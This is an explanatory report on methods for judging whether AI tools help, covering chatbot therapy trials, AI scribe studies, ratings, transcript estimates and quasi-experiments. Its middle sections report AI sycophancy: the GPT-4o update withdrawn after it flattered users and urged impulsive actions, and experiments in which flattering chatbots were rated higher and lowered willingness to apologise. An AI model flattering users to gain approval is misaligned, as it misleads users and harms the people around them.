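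The trial that compared an AI platform with face-to-face group therapy for distressed university students also had a waitlist group. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports 995 students, split about equally among the three groups. After 12 weeks, the AI group had improved on the GAD-7 by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 more than the waitlist group, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Outperforming group therapy was therefore less of an achievement than it sounds, but the comparison with the waitlist group shows that the AI platform did some good.

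*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools controlled trials, and its results differ by outcome. In ten trials with 1,301 people, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. In eight trials with 1,161 people, the difference for anxiety was only 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.15 in favour of the chatbots to 0.09 against them. Anxiety often falls in before-after studies, as it did in the Ash pilot, and these trials suggest that much of that fall might have happened without a chatbot.

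### AI scribes before and after

Most of the early evidence that AI scribes reduce burnout came from pilots without a control group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed doctors and other clinicians in six American health systems before they started using the scribe Abridge and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians also reported less mental effort, more attention for patients and 0.9 fewer hours a week writing notes after work.

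The 13-point fall in burnout is based on only 186 of the study's 451 participants. Just 272 completed both surveys, and some of them were left out of the burnout analysis, partly because one health system hadn't asked about it. If burnout had stayed the same among the 40% who didn't complete both surveys, the fall among all participants would have been about 8 points. The surveys were not anonymous, and Abridge sent them out in five of the six health systems. But the two researchers who analysed the data had no contact with participants, took no money from Abridge, and registered their analysis plan in advance.

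The second survey also changed the questions by adding the words "With Abridge" to the beginning. A doctor who reads "With Abridge, how mentally demanding is it to write your notes?" has to judge the software as well as report on their work, so doctors who like the software may give better scores. Olson and colleagues describe the new wording alongside their secondary outcomes, so it may not have applied to the question about burnout.

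Mass General Brigham in Boston and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta ran larger pilots. Harvard's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* reports that burnout at Mass General Brigham fell by 21.2 percentage points after 84 days. At Emory, the share of clinicians who reported good well-being related to their notes rose by 30.7 points after 60 days. Rebecca Mishuris, the chief medical information officer at Mass General Brigham, said there was "literally no other intervention in our field that impacts burnout to this extent".

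Few users answered the later surveys. Of the 873 clinicians surveyed at Mass General Brigham, about 30% responded at day 42 and 22% at day 84. At Emory, 11% of 557 clinicians responded, or about 60 people. The researchers say the results probably reflect the more enthusiastic users. If burnout hadn't changed among the Mass General Brigham clinicians who didn't answer at day 84, it would have fallen by about 5 points overall instead of 21. The date of the 21-point fall is also uncertain, because a later review places it at day 42.

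That review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), combines three studies of burnout, including Olson's and the one from Mass General Brigham. On average, the odds of burnout roughly halved. None of the three studies had a control group, and averaging them doesn't make up for that. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. They also calculate that the result at a new site would likely fall somewhere between almost no burnout and odds nearly four times as high as before. The range is so wide partly because there are only three studies.

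### AI scribes with a control group

A two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Doctors with no scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds, which may have been because they knew about the study, or perhaps because visits were simpler around the holidays. A before-after study of Nabla would have reported the full 41 seconds as the saving, nearly twice the 23-second difference between the two groups.

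In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), Nabla still saved a statistically significant 9.5% more than the controls. DAX saved only 1.7%, which could be chance. These averages include every doctor who was offered a scribe, and the doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular use might save more.

Although DAX saved no measurable time, it did at least as well as Nabla in surveys of the doctors. Compared with the controls, doctors with DAX reported a reduction in work exhaustion of 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and those with Nabla a reduction of 0.23. Scores for task load and burnout also improved about as much with DAX as with Nabla, or slightly more. Doctors may have found it less tiring to edit drafts than to write notes, or they may have felt better just because they had a scribe. We can't tell which from the trial,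 because every doctor knew whether they had one. Lukac and colleagues say the survey results need confirmation in larger trials.

In a stepped-wedge trial at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians received the AI scribe Abridge in random order, and those still waiting for it served as the control group. Over 24 weeks, Abridge reduced a combined score for exhaustion and detachment from other people by 0.44 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62) and saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Professional fulfilment did not improve significantly.

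The largest comparison didn't use random assignment. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five academic health systems. Most clinicians with a scribe had chosen to have one, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But computer logs recorded their hours, and both groups worked through the same months.

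The table sets out what these studies measured. Times in the comparison of five systems are per eight hours of scheduled patient care.

| Study and outcome | Design | Change among users | Change among controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six health systems, share with burnout | Before-after | −13.1 points | No controls | Unknown |
| Mass General Brigham, share with burnout | Before-after | −21.2 points | No controls | Unknown |
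| Emory, share with good well-being related to notes | Before-after | +30.7 points | No controls | Unknown |
| UCLA, time per note with Nabla | Randomised | −41 seconds | −18 seconds | −23 seconds |
| Wisconsin, exhaustion and detachment score | Randomised, staggered start | Same clinicians as controls | Same clinicians as users | −0.44 points |
| Five systems, total time in records | Non-random comparison | −35 minutes | −10 minutes | −13.4 minutes (adjusted) |
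| Five systems, time on notes | Non-random comparison | −7 minutes | +7 minutes | −16.0 minutes (adjusted) |
| Five systems, visits per week | Non-random comparison | −1.5 | −1.8 | +0.5 (adjusted) |

In the last three rows, the adjusted difference doesn't equal one group's change minus the other's. For the simple changes, the "after" period starts when the first clinician at a site got a scribe, so it includes months when many later users still didn't have one. The adjusted estimates use each clinician's own starting date and, for the two time outcomes, also account for how many patients each clinician saw.

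The comparison of five systems shows that a before-after figure can overstate or understate the benefit. Users' total time in the records fell by 35 minutes, much more than the adjusted saving of 13.4 minutes. But the fall in their time on notes understates the benefit, because people without a scribe were spending more time on notes by the end. Visits fell among users, which might have led a hospital to conclude that scribes slow doctors down. They fell further among non-users, so the before-after figure for visits would have had the wrong sign.

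We can't calculate how much the pilots overstated the effect on burnout, because the controlled trials measured it differently. Olson and colleagues counted clinicians as burnt out if they scored at least 3 on a five-point question, so someone who moved from 3 to 2 no longer counted. The average burnout score in the same study fell only from 4.59 to 4.12 on a ten-point scale. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials report average scores on longer questionnaires, which can't be meaningfully subtracted from a 13-point fall in the share of clinicians who were burnt out. The trials support the claim that scribes make doctors feel less exhausted, but they provide no evidence that one in eight users stops being burnt out because of a scribe.

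It is also unclear how scribes would reduce burnout so much. In the comparison of five systems, work outside normal hours did not fall significantly. Mishuris, the senior author of that comparison, had praised the effect on burnout in 2025. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, she says the time saved is unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout. The rest could come from lower mental effort, the expectation of help, or who answered the surveys.

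### Borrowed benchmarks

A company without a control group may instead compare its users with published figures for people who got no treatment or a sham treatment. Hull and colleagues do this for Ash and argue that its results exceed four benchmarks.

| What Ash users did | Benchmark | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% got worse in depression by week 6 | 12% of people on waitlists got worse | 87 of 305 users gave no score at week 6 |
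| Average depression score fell by 34% | 16% improvement in the control groups of therapy trials | The 16% is probably a share of people, not an average fall |
| Effect sizes of 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety | 0.28 for digital placebos | The 0.28 is for anxiety only |
| Average depression score fell by 34% | 12.5% spontaneous remission | Remission is a share of people, not an average fall |

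Some of these comparisons use different units. The 16% comes from a meta-analysis of response, remission and deterioration, which are all shares of people. "Response" usually means that someone's score at least halved. If 16% of controls responded, that figure should be compared with the share of Ash users whose scores at least halved, not with the average fall in score. The 12.5% has the same problem. The average Ash user still scored 10.2 at week 10, so many users were clearly not in remission.

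The digital placebo figure is a suitable comparison for Ash's anxiety result, and 0.79 is well above 0.28. For depression, the later review by Hosono and colleagues found 0.44, which leaves a smaller gap.

Even in the right units, a benchmark can stand in for a control group only if its participants resemble the users in who they were, how they entered the study, how long they took part and who was still responding at the end. Ash's ten weeks is close to the length of many trials, but its population matches less well. More than a third of Ash users were taking psychiatric medication, so a remission rate for untreated people is not a close comparison. Regression to the mean also differs between studies with different entry cut-offs.

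The before-after studies differ most from controlled trials in how they handle dropout. A trial normally counts everyone it randomised, but the 305 people in the pilot by Hull and colleagues don't include anyone who tried Ash and vanished, and only 160 of them were still answering by week 10. The four-week study of Ash by Van Swearingen and colleagues has the same problem, because its 1,284 participants include only people who completed the last survey. Dropout could most distort the pilot's low rate of deterioration. For that rate to reach 12%, about 32 of the 87 people without a score at week 6 would need to have got worse. That may be unlikely, but people who feel worse have good reason to leave.

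The Therabot trial can be used to test borrowed benchmarks because it had its own control group. Waitlist groups in the review by Tong and colleagues improved by 0.23 standard deviations within eight weeks, which would be about 1.4 points in the Therabot trial. Without a waitlist of their own, the researchers could have subtracted 1.4 from the Therabot group's 7.93-point improvement and estimated the benefit at about 6.5 points, but the actual difference between the trial's two groups was 3.71.

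For Ash, the estimated benefit depends largely on the choice of benchmark. The next table shows how much of the 5.3-point fall in depression scores remains after subtracting each of four possible benchmarks. Effect sizes were converted to points using the starting standard deviation of 4.94, which is only a rough conversion because the reviews may have used other standard deviations.

| Borrowed control group | Expected fall without Ash | What is left |
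|---|---|---|
| Average waitlist, weeks 9 to 24 (0.29) | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Sham digital tools (0.44) | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Controls with severe symptoms, within eight weeks (0.57) | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Therabot's waitlist, week 8 | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |

Hull and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the Therabot trial. But the fall of 5.3 points among Ash users is closer to the 4.2 points on Therabot's waitlist than to the 7.9 points among its users. Of the four control groups, the waitlist is the closest match in some respects, because both studies recruited through Meta ads and both groups seem to have started with an average score of about 15.5. It is a poor match in others, because the Therabot trial lost very few people and its controls had been promised a chatbot. Researchers could reasonably choose different control groups and estimate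 Ash's benefit at anywhere from one point to four, so this comparison doesn't show that the benefit is only one point.

Benchmarks are more useful for catching weak results than for confirming strong ones. If an app's users improve less than most published control groups, the company has little reason to claim a benefit. An improvement above the benchmark is harder to interpret, because a stricter cut-off or dissatisfied users dropping out could produce it even if the app did nothing.

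## Usage, ratings and estimated time savings as evidence

Controlled trials are slow, and companies usually have far more data of other kinds. They know who came back, who gave a reply a thumbs-up and who pays. They can also ask users how many hours they save, or have a language model estimate the time saved from conversation transcripts. Inferring benefit from any of these data requires an added assumption.

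| Evidence | Assumption that turns it into benefit | A case where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits | People come back because the tool leaves them better off | A flattering chatbot that people want to use again, although it makes them less willing to mend a quarrel |
| Thumbs-up ratings | A reply that pleases users now is also good for them later | The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 |
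| Payment | Whoever pays can judge the benefit and bears all the costs | A worker who pays for a tool while colleagues correct its mistakes |
| Surveys of hours saved | Users know how long the work would have taken without AI | METR's developers, who believed AI had saved them time when it had cost them time |
| Estimates from transcripts | The transcript shows all the work, and the user would have done the task anyway | A programmer who uses AI to build something they would otherwise have skipped |

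### The argument from choice

People who keep using a tool know what they wanted from it, what else they could have used and what happened after they closed the app. Researchers lack this information, and a nine-item questionnaire captures very little of it. If someone has used an assistant for six months, could stop at any time and still pays for it, a researcher who thinks it does them no good should be able to explain what the user has got wrong.

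Turning down money to keep using a tool is much better evidence of its benefit than a thumbs-up, because the user gives something up. Some developers declined to join METR's second coding experiment, which paid $50 an hour, because they didn't want to work without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) cites the rising cost of working without AI as a reason to look for cheaper methods than trials.

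Paying for an AI assistant shows only the minimum a user expects to gain from it over the alternatives. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot presumably expects it to be worth at least $20 a month more to them than a free rival, but it could be worth $21 or $2,000 more. Someone who switches from one chatbot to another hasn't shown that either is better than using none.

The argument works best when users see the results quickly and any downsides fall on them. A programmer who asks an assistant for a command learns within seconds whether it runs. Users find it much harder to tell whether a tool saves them time over a month, and the developers in METR's study misjudged this.

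People can also keep using an AI assistant out of habit, whether or not it still helps. Familiarity may even change how useful it seems. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure affected how useful, competent and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. If long-standing users rate a chatbot more highly than new users do, familiarity could be part of the reason.

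Dependence is a harder case, because a dependent user may be right to keep using the assistant. Suppose a man has stopped calling his friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to. Giving it up now would leave him with nobody, so he is right to keep it, and he might pay a lot to do so. His choice is evidence that he is better off keeping the chatbot than losing it today, but not that he is better off than if he had never started using it. A deactivation experiment, which randomly assigns existing users to stop for a time, would also measure only the effect of stopping.

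Some drawbacks of using AI appear only later. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers programmed both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of the median task, but their median score on technical questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%. Most of them would probably choose to use AI again, perhaps rightly, but they would make that choice before anyone had to repair the code.

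Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that some of the time assistants appear to save is only shifted to other people, for example from the person who writes a document to whoever finds the mistakes in it. Lijo proposes calculating how bad an undetected error would have to be to cancel out the time saved. If an assistant saves two hours per report but lets through one extra error in every ten reports, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 20 hours to put right. The writer has little reason to do this calculation, because they gain the two hours and may never hear about the error.

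Workers may also adopt AI because their colleagues have. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) asked American workers whether their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available. Of those who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said yes, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people did. The difference may arise because demanding employers introduce AI sooner. But if widespread use does raise expectations, each worker may need AI to keep up, even if all of them would have preferred the old workload.

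### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In one stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's replies, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

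Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI says that launching the update was "the wrong call" and that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

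An A/B test has a control group, normally chosen at random, so regression to the mean and natural recovery can't explain why the update did well. People probably did prefer it, at least for as long as the test lasted. But the test compared ratings and usage, and a rating someone gives seconds after reading a reply can't reflect what happens when they act on it. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

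Training a model on ratings also makes the ratings less informative. Suppose people give a thumbs-up either because a reply was useful or because it was pleasant. If the model isn't trained on ratings, a rise in thumbs-up may well mean that its replies have become more useful. Training that rewards thumbs-up will favour whichever quality is easier to produce. Flattering someone is often easier than giving them a better answer, so ratings can rise without the replies becoming more useful.

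The episode shows that good ratings can accompany behaviour the company itself considers harmful. OpenAI didn't report measuring the update's effect on users' lives, so we can't tell how many people were worse off. User feedback also helped expose the problem, since OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored over the weekend before the reversal.

### Flattery that users prefer

Experiments can test directly whether people prefer a chatbot that serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with Reddit, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own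 lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

People rated the flattering AI's replies 9% higher for quality in both experiments, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower than with the other AI in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. A company that looked only at ratings and willingness to return would have chosen the flattering version, and some of the harm would have fallen on partners and friends who never used it.

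Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In the second experiment, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some users may have owed no apology. But random assignment should have given both chatbots a similar mix of conflicts, so the difference in willingness came from the chatbots, not from who was in the right.

People may also give an assistant lower ratings for being reliable. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions to produce four assistants. On a test in which a simulated user keeps pushing for a wrong answer, the assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the assistants and another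 198 use one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between assistants, so the ratings were a poor guide to how much each one helped. But the study had only about 50 writers per assistant, so it could have missed a modest difference. The instructions changed the assistants' manner as well as their accuracy, and people may have disliked the bluntness.

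Users don't always prefer more flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings improved as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, but fell when replies became openly flattering. Naveed and Fain, by contrast, found no significant difference in ratings between their most flattering assistant and the ordinary model. Low ratings may sometimes reveal gross flattery, but they are less likely to reveal the amount people already get from popular chatbots. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

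### Advice that people follow

A company could also count how often users act on its assistant's advice, on the assumption that people follow advice that is good for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, tested what happens when people follow an assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies and interests.

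Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Their well-being was no better. Right after the conversation, it was 0.09 points lower than the control group's on a combined scale, perhaps because talking about problems is less pleasant than talking about hobbies. At the follow-up, it was 0.02 points lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, so dropout is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

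Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. Within the problem group, people who followed the advice rated it about a point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and their well-being improved more. People who followed advice about hobbies showed the same pattern, perhaps because people who act on suggestions are more motivated to change their lives or more eager to give researchers the answers they expect. A company that surveyed only its own users would lack this comparison and might take the pattern as proof that the advice worked.

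The paper's full title says that AI advice does not improve well-being, but the trial cannot establish that. The control group also spent 20 minutes with a chatbot, which made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The trial therefore compares two uses of AI rather than AI with no AI, and the two conversations may have helped equally or not at all.

Well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level by the follow-up, so a large lasting benefit from either conversation seems unlikely, though this is only a before-after comparison. The effect of one conversation is also a poor guide to the effect of asking a chatbot for advice every week for a year.

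### Time savings estimated from transcripts

Some companies estimate the counterfactual with a language model. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company's model Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users. One prompt asked how many hours a competent professional with the right skills and background information would need for the same tasks. Another asked how many minutes the user had spent, given the number and complexity of their messages and realistic speeds for reading and typing. The estimated saving is

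saving = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI).

On average, Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that AI reduced the time by about 80%.

Anthropic checked the method in two ways. It reworded the question about professionals and found that Claude gave similar answers, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. It also had Claude read the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real programming tasks and estimate how long each took. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude didn't know the code.

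A rank correlation measures only how well Claude's estimates order tasks by length. If Claude doubled all its estimates of the time tasks take by hand, the correlation would stay the same but the estimated savings would grow. For example, if a task takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes with AI, the saving is 67%, but if Claude estimates two hours by hand, the estimated saving is 83%. Anthropic reports that Claude tends to overestimate, although it underestimates the longest tasks. The developers in METR's study were also fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take, but wrong about the effect of AI.

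The programming tasks also tested only the estimate of time without AI. Anthropic had no measurements of the time users spent with Claude, so it could not check the saving. The prompt asks Claude to include some work outside the chat, such as running code, but Claude mostly has to guess how much there was. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for the time people spend checking and refining the output elsewhere. If a user spends 18 minutes in the chat and 30 more checking the result, the saving on a 90-minute task falls from 80% to 47%. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, such as 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, or even slowdowns, though with earlier models.

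The formula also assumes that the user would have done the task without AI. If someone spends 18 minutes with Claude on a chart they would otherwise have left out, their work takes 18 minutes longer. They may still be better off, but the benefit is the chart's value to them, which could be far less than the value of 90 minutes of a professional's time.

METR applied a similar method to 5,305 coding transcripts from seven of its own staff and found that tasks people would not have done without AI can be common. One staff member labelled eight code changes and judged that about three and a half of them would not have happened without AI. Those changes accounted for 47% of the estimated time that the person's labelled work would have taken without AI. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

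METR's estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person, and METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The model that judged the transcripts usually estimated longer times than people did, partly because staff specialise in the tasks they do and are faster at them than a typical engineer. The estimate could also understate the time AI saves a beginner, who might need a week for something a professional could do in an hour.

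### Surveys of hours saved

Users know more than a transcript shows, including how long they spent checking and whether they would have done the task without AI. But they still have to guess how long it would have taken. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026), respondents reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly put back into research.

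That figure is the average among scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Unless everyone surveyed saved time, the overall average must be lower. For example, if a quarter had saved nothing, the average would be about five hours. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

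Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output. If their estimates don't already subtract checking time, someone who reports saving seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps just over five. The remaining hours may not lead to more discoveries. Faster analysis is less useful if the results then wait months for a laboratory, and 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

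Transcripts show some of the checking that users do. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in an OpenAI programme and found that the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. But if a scientist opens a paper to see whether the AI has described it correctly, the transcript does not show it.

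Of the 20,275 workers who answered Lazer and colleagues' survey, 55% did not use AI regularly and 33% said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours reported saved. The total therefore depends heavily on a small group's guesses. If those workers had really saved half as much as they reported, the total would fall by more than a quarter.

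| Source | Who made the estimate | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | About 80% of the time per task |
| METR | A language model | 33% to 92% of the time on coding tasks, depending on the person |
| Codreanu and colleagues | Scientists who reported a net saving | Nearly 7 hours, or about 17% of a 40-hour week |
| Lazer and colleagues | Workers | At least an hour a week for 33% of workers |

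Anthropic's figure and the scientists' are compatible, since someone who saves 80% of the time on tasks that would have taken nine hours a week saves about seven hours. But both could be wrong in the same direction, because both depend on estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI.

Better questions would remove some of the other errors. In a company survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), employees could report a negative number of hours saved in the past week if an AI tool had slowed them down. Another question covered time lost to colleagues' material that employees suspected was AI-generated. The colleagues would probably not have reported that lost time. However, only 15.8% of employees responded to the survey.

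## Comparison groups formed without random assignment

Records of people who had no assistant during the same months are stronger evidence of its benefit than estimates by users or language models, even without random assignment. But users and non-users often differ in ways that would have affected their results anyway, so every comparison depends on an assumption about those differences.

### Matching

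Matching compares each user with one or more non-users who looked similar before the user got the tool. University of Chicago researchers matched clinicians who used an AI scribe with colleagues who resembled them in specialty, clinic volume and earlier habits in the record system. The scribe users spent 8.5% less time in the record system than their matches and over 15% less time writing notes, according to UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*.

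The scribe caused the whole difference only if the matched clinicians would have spent equal time without it. Statisticians call this assumption unconfoundedness, meaning that who gets the tool is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics (Imbens and Xu, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, 2024). Matching also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of user has some similar non-users. If every cardiologist in a hospital has a scribe, its records can't show how long cardiologists would take without one. Exact matches are rare when there are dozens of characteristics, so researchers often match on the propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics would use the tool.

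Records miss many of the differences between doctors who volunteer for an AI scribe and those who don't. A volunteer may have just resolved to go home on time, for example, and may start writing shorter notes for that reason. Researchers can partly check for such differences by comparing the matched groups on something they didn't match on, such as time spent on notes a year earlier.

Matching on a single earlier measurement can also bias the comparison through regression to the mean. Suppose clinicians who volunteer for a scribe usually spend 70 minutes a day on notes, while the others spend 50, and within each group one month's figure correlates with the next at 0.6. A researcher pairs volunteers and non-volunteers who all spent 60 minutes last month. That was a light month for the volunteers and a heavy one for the others, so without any scribe the volunteers would rise to about 64 minutes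 and the others would fall to about 56. A scribe that had no effect would therefore appear to add eight minutes a day. Matching on an average of many months would shrink this error.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series requires data only from the tool's users, but it requires many measurements of them. Researchers fit a trend to the period before the tool arrived, project it forward, and compare the projection with what happened. A before-after study assumes that nothing would have changed without the tool, whereas this design assumes only that the existing trend would have continued. To test that assumption, researchers can pretend that the tool arrived six months earlier and check whether they find an effect at that date, when there should be none.

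A trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows what a trend can and can't correct. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave a randomly chosen 2,895 of them an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. The table compares the four weeks before Alibaba introduced the assistant with the four weeks after.

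| Outcome | Before-after change among agents with the assistant | Effect of access, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat | 5.0% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Time to identify the problem | 6.2% shorter | 7.9% shorter |
| Customer rating (1–5) | 0.11 higher | 0.042 higher |

The columns average the data in slightly different ways, so they are only roughly comparable, but the assistant probably didn't cause most of the fall in chat length. Most of the agents had started four or five months earlier and may still have been getting faster, which a long enough series would have shown. But the four weeks with the assistant included the Lunar New Year, and nobody could predict from a December and January trend how a holiday changes customers' problems.

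### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that went through the same holiday. It subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before).

An invented example, in minutes a day spent on notes:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with a scribe | 60 | 48 | −12 |
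| Doctors without one | 50 | 45 | −5 |

The estimated effect is −12 − (−5) = −7, a saving of seven minutes. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, so they can start at different levels. However, they must share a trend, meaning that the doctors with a scribe would also have improved by five minutes without it. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups changed in parallel in the months before the scribe was introduced.

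Difference-in-differences fails when people adopt a tool just after a bad period. Suppose two groups of doctors normally spend 50 minutes on notes, and one group asks for a scribe after a bad month in which they spent 60. The scribe has no effect, but their time returns to 50 anyway, while the other group's stays at 50. The estimate is (50 − 60) − (50 − 50) = −10 minutes, which wrongly attributes the whole recovery to the scribe. The comparison group can't correct for this because it had no bad month to recover from.

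Economists call such a bad spell an Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed that people's earnings tended to fall shortly before they entered job training. Researchers can't see the dip if they have only one measurement from before adoption. If they have several, they can see the users diverge from the other group just before adopting the tool, and can compare them with non-users who had an equally bad month. They could also take the baseline from before the dip, but that assumes the dip was temporary. If it was the start of a lasting decline, a useful tool could look harmful. In the Camden trial, moving the baseline back a year made an apparent success look like a failure.

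*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) combined matching with difference-in-differences to study Cursor, the code editor that most of METR's developers used. It matched 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by an estimated 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and the complexity of the code by 42%, and these increases lasted.

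The two groups of projects had moved in parallel before adoption on all the outcomes, which suggests that slow trends don't explain the later difference. The timing of adoption could still explain it. A team might install Cursor because it is about to build a big new feature. Its output would then have jumped that month anyway, and checking earlier months wouldn't reveal this. The gain disappeared after two months, which fits that explanation. He and colleagues suggest instead that the novelty wore off and some developers stopped using Cursor. The data can't rule out either explanation.

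The study estimates what Cursor added to whatever developers were already using, rather than the effect of AI compared with no AI. Of the projects with Cursor, 382 may have used other AI tools as well, and many of the matched projects probably did too. The tools were also far weaker than today's.

### Staggered roll-outs

Companies often introduce a tool to one team after another. Researchers can then compare teams that already have the tool with teams still waiting for it, which are likely to be a closer match than people who refused it. The comparison works only if the order of the roll-out is unrelated to how the teams' results would have changed without the tool. If managers start with struggling teams, any recovery those teams would have made anyway will look like an effect of the tool. The comparison is more credible if the order depends on something like when a trainer can visit each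 office.

The best-known example is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant built on an early language model, before ChatGPT was released. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

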